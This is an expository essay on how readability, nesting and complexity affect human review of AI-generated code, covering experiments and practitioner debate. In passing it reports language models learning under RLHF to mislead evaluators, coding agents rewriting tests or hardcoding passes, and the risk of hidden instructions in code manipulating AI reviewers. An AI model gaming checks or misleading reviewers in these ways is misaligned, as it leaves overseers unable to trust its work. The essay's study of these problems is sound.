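# Code Readability and Complexity as Barriers to Catching Bugs in AI-Generated Code

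## How code is reviewed, and what makes it readable or complex

Code review means reading a program, or a proposed change to one, to decide whether it is correct and acceptable. Software teams developed it for code written by colleagues, and now also use it on code from language models, the AI systems that produce text and programs in response to a written request. Reviewers sometimes approve programs that are wrong. One suspected cause is that the code is hard to follow, since people who cannot work out what a program does will struggle to notice that it does the wrong thing. How much this matters depends on what reviewers do and on several different properties of code that people tend to call "readable".

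A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written. Programmers divide it into functions that each take an input and return an output. A bug is a fault in the instructions that gives a wrong result for at least some inputs. Reviewers can look for bugs by reading the instructions and reasoning about what they do in general. They can also trace the code by picking an input and working through the lines by hand, noting what changes at each step. Or they can run the code, often with unit tests, which are small checks that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one.

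Large companies expect reviewers to understand a change and judge whether it is correct. Every change at Google needs a "correctness and comprehension check" from another engineer, who confirms that the code does what its author claims. Under Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, reviewers read every changed line and check the logic, the tests and the readability of the design.

Review is less uniform in practice. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 real reviews of changes ranging from 2 lines to more than 34,000. Most were pull requests, which are changes a programmer submits for review before the project merges them. In 23 of the 25 sessions, the reviewer first gathered context from the title, the description and any earlier discussion. Reviewers mostly read small changes from top to bottom. They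 broke larger ones into chunks or sorted the parts by difficulty. As they read, they compared the code with the solution they had expected and with the one they thought ideal. They ran the code in only four sessions.

The size of a change also affected how much of it reviewers tried to understand. One reviewer, asked why they had covered only part of a change, said it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". Another said that on a really big change he trusts the automated tests and assumes existing behaviour is intact if they all pass. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues chose these reviewers for their reputation or long experience, and each knew a researcher was watching, so everyday reviewing is probably less thorough.

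### A leap-year function with a missing rule

A small example shows how a wrong program can get past a sensible reviewer. In the modern calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, but 2000 was. The following Python function leaves out the rule about 400.

```python
def is_leap(year):
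    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, `==` means "equals" and `!=` means "does not equal". The function therefore returns True when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, and False otherwise.

Here is a second version of the same function.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    result = False
    skip = False
    if year % 4 == 0:
        if year % 100 == 0:
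            skip = True
        if not skip:
            result = True
    return result
```

`result` and `skip` are flags, variables that hold True or False and that the program sets in one place and uses in another. Tracing the year 2000 takes several steps. Both flags start as False. The year divides by 4, so the computer enters the indented block. It also divides by 100, so `skip` becomes True. The next condition requires `skip` to be False, so the computer doesn't run the line that would set `result` to True, and the function returns False. The trace is shorter in the one-line version, where the first condition holds, the second fails, and the answer is False.

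| Year | Correct answer | Both versions return |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False |
| 2024 | True | True |
| 1900 | False | False |
| 2000 | True | False |

The two versions contain the same mistake and give the same output for every year, so no test can distinguish them. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns reviewers to the one-line version or the nested version and gives everyone the same time and tools. If one group finds the bug more often than the other, by more than chance would explain, the form of the code must be responsible. If the two versions solved different problems or contained different bugs, the difference could just as well come from a harder problem or a subtler bug.

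### Why passing a few tests does not show correctness

The first three years in the table are a reasonable set of tests because they cover an ordinary year, a leap year and the exception for centuries. The function passes all three and fails only on years divisible by 400. A reviewer who tested years at random would hit one of those once in 400 tries on average, and a hundred random tests would miss the bug about 78 percent of the time. Reviewers who remember the rule about 400 will think of testing 2000, but they could also have found the bug by reading the code.

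In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gives the example of a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. The circuit has 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests covers a negligible fraction of these cases and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. A convincing demonstration of correctness requires looking inside the mechanism and reasoning from its structure. For a program, that means reading its text or having some other way to reason about it.

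Testers can use the code's structure too, by choosing inputs that send the computer down every route through the code. Programmers call this white-box testing. It would not have caught the leap-year bug, because the tests on 2023, 2024 and 1900 already exercise every route through either version of the function, and all three pass. The rule about 400 has no route of its own because the programmer never wrote it, so someone has to compare the code with the calendar to find the omission. The US standards agency NIST warned in a 1996 guide to structured testing that if a program fails to implement a requirement, tests built from the program may not detect the omission.

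Evaluators of AI-written code often have little time for any of this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience ten minutes per program to judge a language model's solutions to algorithmic problems. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 unit tests per program and kept the inputs simple, avoiding large numbers, for example. Each problem came with about 34 tests that people had written without a time limit. The leap-year function in the example above has to pass a similar check of two or three simple tests.

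### Cyclomatic complexity

The nested version looks more complicated than the one-line version, and programmers have a standard way to measure complexity. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) wanted to identify pieces of software that would be hard to test or maintain. The usual method at the time was to limit their length, but even a 50-line program made of 25 simple conditions in a row can have 33.5 million different routes through it. McCabe counted independent paths, a smallest set of routes that can be combined to produce all the others. He didn't count every route because a program with a loop may have infinitely many.

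To do this, one draws the program as a graph. Each node is a block of instructions that the computer always runs together, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. The cyclomatic complexity M is then

M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs. A single function forms one graph, so P is 1. There is a shortcut for hand calculation: count the decision points, meaning the places where the computer can go one of two ways, and add one.

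The one-line version's graph has three nodes: the check on 4, the check on 100, and the return. If the first check fails, the computer goes directly to the return. If it succeeds, the computer goes to the second check and then to the return. That makes three edges, so M = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2.

The nested version has six nodes:

1. set both flags to False and check whether the year divides by 4
2. check whether it divides by 100
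3. set `skip` to True
4. check `skip`
5. set `result` to True
6. return `result`

Eight edges connect the six nodes (1–2, 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6), so M = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. The shortcut of counting the `if` lines and adding one gives the same result, 3 + 1 = 4.

The count for the one-line version depends on how "and" is treated. McCabe counted a condition of the form "if A and B" as two decisions, because a programmer could write it as one `if` inside another. Under NIST's more exact rule, an "and" adds one when the language stops checking as soon as the first part fails, as Python does. The one-line version has no `if`, so its "and" is the only decision and M is 2. If the programmer had written "if A and B, return True; otherwise return False", the `if` would count as well and M would be 3. A tool that ignored "and" would report 1 for the one-line version, so figures from different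 tools are not always comparable.

The nested version's graph contains five routes from start to finish, but the computer can follow only three of them, which the score of 4 doesn't show. For example, the graph includes a route that sets `skip` to True and then sets `result` to True, but the computer can never take it. NIST uses the term "actual complexity" for the number of independent paths that real inputs can exercise, which here is 3. A person reading the nested version has to work out which combinations of flags are impossible, which the one-line version doesn't require.

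McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 per module, which he called reasonable "but not magical". Both leap-year functions score far below that. The measure depends only on decisions, so length, names and comments don't affect it. Renaming `skip` to `is_century` would arguably make the nested version easier to follow, but it would still score 4. NIST's guide includes a 282-line module with a complexity of 1 and a 30-line module with a complexity of 28. Whether such scores predict how hard people find code to check is an empirical question.

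### Readability, comprehension and finding the bug

*Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) defines readability as a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand, and distinguishes it from complexity. Readability in this sense depends mostly on local, line-by-line features such as layout, whereas measures of complexity usually reflect the size of a program's parts and how they interact.

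The distinction between essential and accidental complexity goes back to the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, so every correct program has to deal with it. In a leap-year function, this includes the rules for 4, 100 and 400. Accidental complexity comes from how someone wrote the program, and the two flags in the nested version are an example.

Comprehension is whether a person reading the code knows what it does. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they give people tasks. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 such experiments from 1979 to 2019. The measures it describes include the time people take, their answers to questions about the code, their own ratings of how well they understood it, and physiological signals. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) reports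 that the few studies comparing common measures mostly find that they do not correlate, so a coding style that makes people faster may not make their answers more accurate.

Bug detection, or whether a reader finds a fault that is there, is easy to confuse with comprehension, partly because some experimenters measure comprehension by how quickly people find a defect. Someone can understand the one-line version of the leap-year function perfectly, predict its output for any year, and still approve it because they have forgotten the rule about 400. Someone else can make no sense of the nested version but catch the bug by trying the year 2000 on a hunch. Wyrich describes a model of debugging by the researcher David Gilmore that fits the first case. In that model, a programmer finds a bug by noticing a mismatch between their picture of the program and their picture of the problem, and clear code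 helps only with the picture of the program. An experiment in which readable code improves comprehension is therefore indirect evidence about review, and weaker than an experiment that counts the bugs people caught.

### When approval becomes a training target

Human judgments of code also shape the models that write it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs that would be rated highly. Asking people to rate every output would cost too much, so training normally relies on a proxy reward, an automatic score that stands in for the quality developers want. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem. If those tests checked the years 2023 and 2024, the faulty leap-year function would earn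 the full reward.

The false approval rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong programs that an evaluator judges correct. An evaluator who sees 50 wrong programs and approves 30 of them has a false approval rate of 60 percent, regardless of how they judge correct programs. Overall accuracy can hide a high false approval rate. If nine in ten programs are correct, an evaluator who approves everything is right 90 percent of the time but catches no bugs.

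## Four views on whether reviewers need readable code

People who build and study software disagree about how much it matters whether reviewers can follow AI-written code. In *The last reader*, Ward (2026) imagines a senior engineer with one last pull request to review before their company leaves all reading of code to AI. The tests pass and the feature works, but the engineer can't follow the code, which has strange names and dense logic. They must choose between approving it and asking for a version they understand.

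Some people would insist on the clearer version because they think nobody can oversee code they can't follow. Others think the engineer's attention, the size of the change and the quality of the tests matter far more than names and layout. A third group warns that a clearer version could also make a bug easier to overlook. A fourth group would approve the code as it is if something other than a human reader had checked it. Many writers hold more than one of these views.

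The largest collection of such arguments is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026). They gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers used these claims to build a causal diagram, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links. Each link is a claim that one factor affects another, for example that a heavier workload makes reviewers read less deeply. The diagram shows what practitioners argue, not how many of them agree, and the researchers did not test the claims. They warn that this kind of writing over-represents vocal early adopters and companies with products to sell, and that AI may have written some of it.

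### Oversight depends on legible code

People can control what AI systems do only if they can tell good work from bad. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an output legible if people can understand it well enough to spot any error. They compare this to written court opinions, which explain a decision so that the public has grounds to trust it. Legibility in this sense means that people accept correct outputs and aren't fooled by incorrect ones that look similar.

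The worry is that training can make a model's answers harder for people to follow. If developers reward only correctness, the model can drift towards solutions that are right but look nothing like a person's. Kirchner and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, observed this with school mathematics. They also found that keeping solutions legible reduced accuracy somewhat, which they call a legibility tax. For code, they offer only an illustration, a fast but cryptic sorting program of the kind a superhumanly capable AI might write.

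Hurried people take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues note that a reward based on human approval inherits these weaknesses. A model can therefore learn to win approval without getting better at the task, which they describe as a consequence of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Developers use RLHF to control AI systems, but Wen and colleagues note that it may leave people wrongly believing that they are in control. They also report that their trained model wrote less readable programs.

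Practitioners add that AI-written code often comes without anyone's reasons for writing it. When a colleague writes a change, the reviewer can ask what it was for. One writer in Agarwal and colleagues' sample says that with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs code with little supervision, "you're reconstructing intent". Several others describe a growing "comprehension debt", the gap between the code a team owns and the code its members understand. They expect this debt to make later reviews worse, because reviewers will know less about the system each change has to fit into.

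Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quotes a related argument from another programmer, Armin Ronacher. Before agents, people who wanted to change a colleague's code usually had to read it and ask questions, which was slow. Ronacher concedes that much of this time was wasted, but says that some of it went into passing one person's understanding on to another.

Some evidence suggests that engineers feel this gap. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The survey also measured confidence rather than bug detection. Missing intent is a different problem from unreadable text, since a function can have perfect names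 and a tidy layout while nobody on the team knows why it exists.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) argues that poor internal code quality affects AI agents much as it affects human developers. If so, teams have a reason to keep code well organised even if only agents read it.

### Attention, size and tests matter more than readability

Fewer people say outright that readability is a minor factor. The case for this view comes mostly from what people blame when reviews fail, and from doubts that reviewers ever found many bugs.

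*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 14 percent were about defects. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the software engineer David Poll, who accepts that reviewers catch some bugs but thinks people greatly overstate that role. For Poll, the question in a review is "Should this be part of my product?" Fowler similarly sees review as mainly a way to keep a code base healthy.

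These points support the view less strongly than they seem to. The 14 percent measures what reviewers wrote about, not what share of the bugs they found. Even if reviewers find few bugs, hard-to-follow code could be one of the reasons. Fowler's position is also compatible with valuing readability, since people can't easily maintain code they can't understand.

The argument from workload is stronger. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, the average change grew by 106 percent in significant lines, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent. Together, these figures suggest roughly three times as much code per developer. Houck also cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7 percent of their time on review. A team can't review three times as much code without taking time from other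 work or reading less carefully.

Writers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describe some reviewers who start "skimming, not reading" and others who spend more of the week on review, get tired of it and begin to approve changes automatically. Good variable names can't help a reviewer who never reads the line with the bug. On this account, a team that wants to catch more bugs should make changes smaller, give reviewers more time and write better tests before it worries about style.

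In August 2026 Willison wrote that looking over every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. He still expects programmers to take responsibility for their code, and in March he told them not to send colleagues pull requests they hadn't reviewed themselves. People who doubt the importance of readability can also point to null results in software engineering, including experiments in which better variable names made no measurable difference.

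Workload and readability may not be separate causes, though. Agarwal and colleagues' paper includes the claim that reviewers take longer to work through code whose purpose they don't know. If clearer code is faster to read, a busy reviewer has more attention left for everything else.

### Readable code can make a bug convincing

Consider another version of the faulty leap-year function.

```python
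def is_leap(year):
    # Every fourth year is a leap year, except century years.
    is_century = year % 100 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0 and not is_century
```

This version gives the same wrong answer for 2000 as the earlier ones, but it is probably the easiest to read. The comment explains the rule, and the name `is_century` fits what the variable holds. A reviewer who compares the comment with the code could be falsely reassured because they match, since both leave out the exception for years divisible by 400. A reviewer has to trace the version with two flags by hand, and might happen to try 2000 along the way.

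Agarwal and colleagues call this quality "surface plausibility", meaning that code looks clean and conventional whether or not it works. Many practitioners in their sample say it makes reviewers less careful. One writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another that reviewers approve professional-looking code faster. Others are deliberately suspicious of AI-written code. One reads every line "like it's a puzzle", which presumably catches more bugs but takes longer.

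In *Why Do Experienced Engineers Distrust AI Code That Works?*, the pseudonymous blogger aijoeai says that reviewers tend to scrutinise clumsy code and readily approve code that seems to come from an expert. This habit might fail with AI-written code because, aijoeai argues, reviewers can no longer judge its reliability by its fluency. The blogger advises them to look at what the code affects. A mistake in routine code that moves data around inside a program may waste thirty seconds, whereas a mistake in a script that alters a company's live database can do serious damage.

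These recollections can't show that the polish caused engineers to miss bugs, because an engineer who approved tidy code with a bug doesn't know whether they would have caught it in messy code. The argument is also compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' definition of legibility, since code that misleads its readers isn't legible under that definition, however neat it looks. The disagreement is about whether ordinary good style makes code legible in that sense or only makes it look trustworthy.

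### People can stop reading the code

Some teams already ship code that no person has read. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes StrongDM's AI team, which builds security software. The team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code.

McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025. They didn't get far until they added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. A function that always returns True can pass a narrow test without doing its job, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match faulty code. The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. They often kept these outside the code base so that the coding agents couldn't write code to fit them. They estimated what share of all runs through the scenarios would probably satisfy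 the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, they built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs.

On its *Techniques* page, StrongDM compares its code to the weights of an AI model, the huge set of numbers that training produces and nobody reads line by line. The team judges the code's correctness only by what the code does. Dijkstra's objection to testing applies here, because scenarios can miss a whole class of inputs, however many the team runs. McCarthy's measure, though, is a probability of satisfaction, not a proof that the software is correct.

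In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that agents can serve every purpose of review, including explaining the code to newcomers, at lower cost. He calls it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it, because the queue grows and reviewers approve changes when the code looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Others make the same complaint about polished code, but Monperrus concludes that teams should stop relying on human readers. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

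In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain proposes that people review the specification, which describes what a program should do, before any agent writes code. Separate layers of automatic checks would then compare the program with the specification. If agents can handle the code, Jain asks, "what does it matter if we can read it or not?" Jain runs a company that sells tools for AI-assisted engineering. The editor who published the essay was "not there yet".

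Anthropic's Claude Code team tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo, according to Wang and colleagues' *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). The team asks what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the AI model Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the product's code, and the team says that nobody has a complete mental picture of that code.

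Osmani, a co-author of the Claude Code post, used to advise people to review every line of generated code. He now thinks this is unnecessary, but that every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it. He thinks how quickly an industry can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo the failures that get through. He says he isn't neutral, since he helps build a tool that writes code.

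### Practitioners' replies

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. He thinks hidden scenarios are a promising answer and compares them to hiring an outside team of testers. But McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, and Willison says the approach would be much less interesting to him if it added $20,000 a month per engineer.

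Replacing the reader also moves the difficulty into writing the specification. One commenter on Jain's essay objects that a full specification is harder to write than code because ordinary words are ambiguous, unlike programming languages. If the specification for the leap-year function leaves out the rule about 400, an agent can follow it perfectly and every check derived from it will pass. A human reader who knows the calendar might notice the omission.

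AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, complains that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, not a controlled comparison, but they support a concern that Monperrus shares. He recommends several independent models and warns that an attacker could hide instructions in the code to manipulate an AI reviewer. He also says that whether agents or people find more defects is an open question, and his claim that agents already review code well enough depends heavily on the answer.

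*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for software and that regulators aren't prepared for it, an objection that better tests would not settle.

Other practitioners think the answer depends on the stakes. The blogger ezyang (2026) treats review as a stand-in for the question of whether the code's quality matters, and says it matters more when the code has many users or does something irreversible. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Quality*, accepts unread code for prototypes and throwaway projects, but says that something has to read it once the stakes rise. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, has decided to work as though he couldn't read the code, to force himself to build better checks, but he says it isn't yet safe to stop reading.

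Teams differ in how much they rely on people to review agent-written code. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. But Agarwal and colleagues found a move back towards human review in public projects on GitHub. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Some of the reviewers were the developers who had asked the agent for the code, so whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether those developers count as independent reviewers.

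### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can address.

- Does the form of a program change how many bugs reviewers find? People who want legible code expect reviewers to catch more bugs in a clearer version of the same faulty program. People who blame workload and weak tests expect little difference.
- Do names, comments and familiar patterns help reviewers or mislead them? They could do both, by speeding up the reading of correct code while making wrong code more convincing.
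- Does training make the form of code worse? Wen and colleagues report less readable programs after training on a substitute for human approval. If reviewers trust polish, however, the same pressure could produce wrong code that is unusually neat.
- Is the complexity avoidable? A model can rewrite code to remove accidental complexity. If the difficulty is essential to the problem, every correct solution will be hard to check, and asking for simpler code may mean accepting a worse program.
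- Can something else replace human reading? If tests, AI reviewers or computer-checked proofs catch the bugs that careful readers would catch, readability matters much less for correctness. Teams would still have to decide who answers for the code and who can repair it when the checks fail.

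## Does convoluted structure make bugs harder to find?

Researchers have seldom compared how many reviewers find the same bug in plain and convoluted versions of a program. Far more often, they have shown people short pieces of code and asked what each one prints. Those experiments show fairly consistently that certain structures make people misread code. The evidence that these structures also make people miss more bugs is thin, and much of it comes from a single experiment on nesting.

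### Atoms of confusion

In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues tried to measure what makes code confusing instead of relying on experts' opinions. They counted a reader as confused when the reader predicted a different output from the one the code produces. An "atom of confusion" is the smallest code pattern that confuses readers more often than a plainer version that does the same thing.

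Two of the researchers searched the winning entries of a contest for the most obscure C programs and chose 19 patterns that might confuse readers. They then asked 73 students to work out by hand what small programs print, some with a pattern and some with its plain replacement. The programs averaged four lines and used meaningless names such as V1. Fifteen of the patterns caused significantly more errors. Writing the number 11 as `013`, which is base 8 in C, had the largest effect, lowering the share of correct answers by 60 percentage points. The weakest of the 15 lowered it by 10. The other four patterns, including lines of code that have no effect on the result, made no significant difference.

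The researchers call one of the confirmed patterns "logic as control flow". Here is an example in Java.

```java
int a = 2;
int b = 5;
boolean ok = ++a > 0 || ++b > 0;
System.out.println(a + " " + b);
```

`++a` adds one to `a` and gives the new value, and `||` means "or". A plain version does the same thing in separate steps.

```java
int a = 2;
int b = 5;
a = a + 1;
boolean ok = a > 0;
if (!ok) {
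    b = b + 1;
    ok = b > 0;
}
System.out.println(a + " " + b);
```

Both versions print "3 5". In the short one, the computer raises `a` to 3, which is greater than 0. An "or" is true as soon as its first part is true, so the computer never reaches `++b`, and `b` stays at 5. A reader who sees two `++` signs and adds one to each variable will predict "3 6". In the plain version, the `if` makes it obvious that the second addition happens only sometimes.

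In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) recorded 14 programmers talking through snippets like this. Three of them got this pattern wrong, each for a different reason. One thought both additions happen "before the statement is executed". Another forgot that the computer can stop early, or thought the rule didn't apply. The third knew of the rule but had it backwards, believing that a false first part would make the computer stop early.

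Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students and 14 patterns. Each student predicted the output of up to seven randomly chosen programs, with no time pressure. Students were wrong on 37 percent of the programs that contained one of the patterns and 13 percent of the plain ones. Seven of the 14 patterns made a significant difference on their own.

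The table compares some of the results. On the scale used for C, the researchers call 0.1 a small effect and 0.6 a very large one.

| Pattern | Effect size in C | Wrong answers in Java, with the atom | Wrong answers in Java, plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written in base 8 | 0.60 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 22 |
| Logic as control flow | 0.41 | 22 of 27 | 8 of 28 |
| `x++` inside a larger statement | 0.34 | 17 of 31 | 3 of 35 |
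| Conversion between types of number | 0.29 | 13 of 23 | 1 of 19 |
| One-line short form of if–else | 0.23 | 6 of 29 | 0 of 27 |
| `if` without braces around its lines | 0.14 | 13 of 32 | 4 of 31 |
| Variable that never changes | 0.00 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 27 |

Langhout and Aniche say that students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make mistakes on the seven significant patterns. These figures are odds ratios. Each is the number of wrong answers per right answer with the pattern, divided by the same figure without it. When errors are common, an odds ratio is much larger than the change in the error rate. For logic as control flow, the odds ratio is 11, but the error rate rose less than threefold, from 29 to 81 percent.

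The odds ratio of 56 is especially unreliable. It comes from code with no braces and no indentation, which 17 of 33 students got wrong, while all 26 students who saw the plain version got it right. The ratio can't be calculated when one count is zero, so Langhout and Aniche added 0.5 to every count. The resulting 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 999. Their combined odds ratio for all 14 patterns, 3.8 with an interval from 2.7 to 5.4, is a more reliable summary.

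Students often failed to recognize which code would mislead them. In a second task, they saw both versions of a program side by side and chose the more confusing one. Only 8 of 28 chose the version with the number conversion, which had misled more than half of the students who saw it alone. For the base-8 number, more students chose the plain version than the one with the atom. This matters for review because reviewers can ask a colleague to rewrite code that looks confusing, but they have no reason to slow down over a line that looks ordinary.

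Gopstein and Iannacone's team also tested four whole programs that had won a contest. They removed the odd layout and the meaningful names, then made one version of each program with the atoms and one without. None of the 43 participants saw both versions of the same program. Those who read a version without atoms were five times as likely to get the entire output right, half as likely to get lost and a quarter as likely to give up.

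These patterns are far denser in contest-winning programs than in ordinary code. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied 14 popular C and C++ projects in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* and found that the 15 patterns occur millions of times in programs like the Linux kernel. Langhout and Aniche report the density in that study as one atom per 23 lines. A reviewer of ordinary code will therefore see many atoms, but usually with simpler code around them.

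Some style guides, including those for Linux and NASA, even recommend patterns that misled readers, such as leaving out braces. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports that other researchers have linked atoms to bug-prone code in Java projects. That link doesn't show that reviewers overlook bugs near atoms, since programmers might misunderstand the patterns when they write them, or difficult parts of a program might contain more of both.

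### Loops, nesting and idioms

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, tested larger structures on 222 professional programmers with an average of 5.6 years' experience. Most of their snippets did the same job, checking whether a number lies in any of several ranges, so that differences in difficulty would come from how the code was written. In an online game, each participant received 11 to 14 of the 40 snippets and typed what each would print while a clock counted down from 60 or 90 seconds.

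| Change in the code | Average time for a correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| `if` statements → `for` loops | 17.8 s → 40.5 s | 21% → 39% |
| Flat → most deeply nested | 17.4 s → 21.4 s | 12% → 25% |
| No negation → one "not" around the whole condition | 24.0 s → 26.7 s | 8% → 36% |
| Loop over a whole list → loop that skips one or both ends | 15.5 s → 15.0 s | 23% → 39% |
| Loop counting up → loop counting down | 16.2 s → 20.6 s | 23% → 34% |

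The differences in time for negation and for skipped ends could be due to chance. The other differences in the table are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The loops more than doubled the reading time, but they also required arithmetic or list look-ups that the `if` statements didn't. The comparison of flat and nested code has a similar complication. The flat version checks one range after another, as in `x>0 && x<10 || x>20 && x<30`. The most deeply nested version splits the ranges in the middle and then splits each half again, so the reader has to remember which part they are in. It also breaks up the flat version's numerical order and repeated pattern.

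That regularity may itself help. Ajami and colleagues mention earlier proposals that repetitive code is easier to read because people can apply what they learned from one part to the next. Their experiment didn't separate the effect of depth from that of losing the pattern.

More nesting didn't always make code harder to understand. When Ajami and colleagues replaced one long condition with simple nested `if` statements, people took slightly less time on average, but nearly all the comparisons showed no significant difference. Wiese, Rafferty and colleagues describe students who understood code about equally well whether its control flow joined conditions, as experts prefer, or followed the style of novices. One way of adding "not" to the ranges didn't slow people down, but others did.

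The results on idioms, which are familiar ways of writing common operations, are the most relevant to code reviewers. Programmers usually go through a list of `n` items with `for (i=0; i<n; i++)`, which starts at the first item, numbered 0, and ends after the last. Ajami and colleagues changed this loop so that it started at 1, stopped one item early, or both. Participants spent no longer on the altered loops but got 39 percent of them wrong, compared with 23 percent for loops that covered the whole list. The paper's closing summary lists unusual loop bounds as having no significant effect, which is true only of the time participants took.

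Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, attributes the errors to people recognising a standard piece of code and expecting it to do the standard thing. Unlike the comparisons of nesting, the loop comparison changes what the code does, so it can't isolate the effect of structure. But a loop that accidentally skips the first item is a classic bug, and professionals in this comparison misread such loops without slowing down.

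Loops that count down took 27 percent longer than loops that count up. One of the two countdown loops also skipped an item, so the higher error rate in the table isn't due only to counting down.

Studies of indentation disagree. In *Indentation in Source Code*, Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues reported large effects on how well 20 participants read control flow. *Indentation*, an eye-tracking study in which 22 participants worked out the output of Java snippets, found no sign that the level of indentation mattered. Feitelson points out that an experiment on indentation needs a task that depends on which lines belong together. Langhout and Aniche's results fit this. Missing indentation misled half of their students when the code also lacked braces, but only 2 of 33 when braces marked the blocks.

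### Experiments that look for bugs

*Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión* (Lubo Argumedo, 2019) came closer to a direct test. This master's thesis describes an online experiment with 275 participants, which Johnson and colleagues also published as a conference paper in 2019. The experiment used 32 Java methods, some correct and some with a logical error. In each group, some methods followed a readability rule and others broke it. The two rules were to minimise nesting and to avoid `do-while` loops, which run once before checking whether to continue.

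People read the less nested code faster and were more confident that they understood it. According to the English abstract, the result "suggests" an improvement in finding bugs. Avoiding `do-while` loops had no significant effect on understanding, time, confidence or ease of finding bugs.

This favors simpler code, but it is weaker evidence than a count of bugs caught and missed. The thesis analyses understanding, time, confidence and readability ratings under separate headings, but has none for bug detection. The gain in confidence is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who feels sure about a wrong program is more likely to approve it. Lubo Argumedo presents the work as a first systematic attempt to study readability rules in both correct and incorrect code, which suggests that little evidence of this kind existed by 2019. Johnson later co-authored *An eye tracking study assessing source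 code readability rules for program comprehension* (Park, Johnson and colleagues, 2024).

Some bugs are hard to find because the evidence for them lies in several places. Suppose one function numbers the months from 0 to 11, and a function in another file expects 1 to 12. Each looks fine by itself, and a reviewer can find the bug only by connecting the two. Researchers call such faults delocalised, a term associated with the inspection experiments of Dunsmore, Roper and Wood. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises an experiment on object-oriented programs, which bundle data with the functions that use it. The experimenters concluded that people struggle to find delocalised faults, and that object-oriented structure makes these faults more likely.

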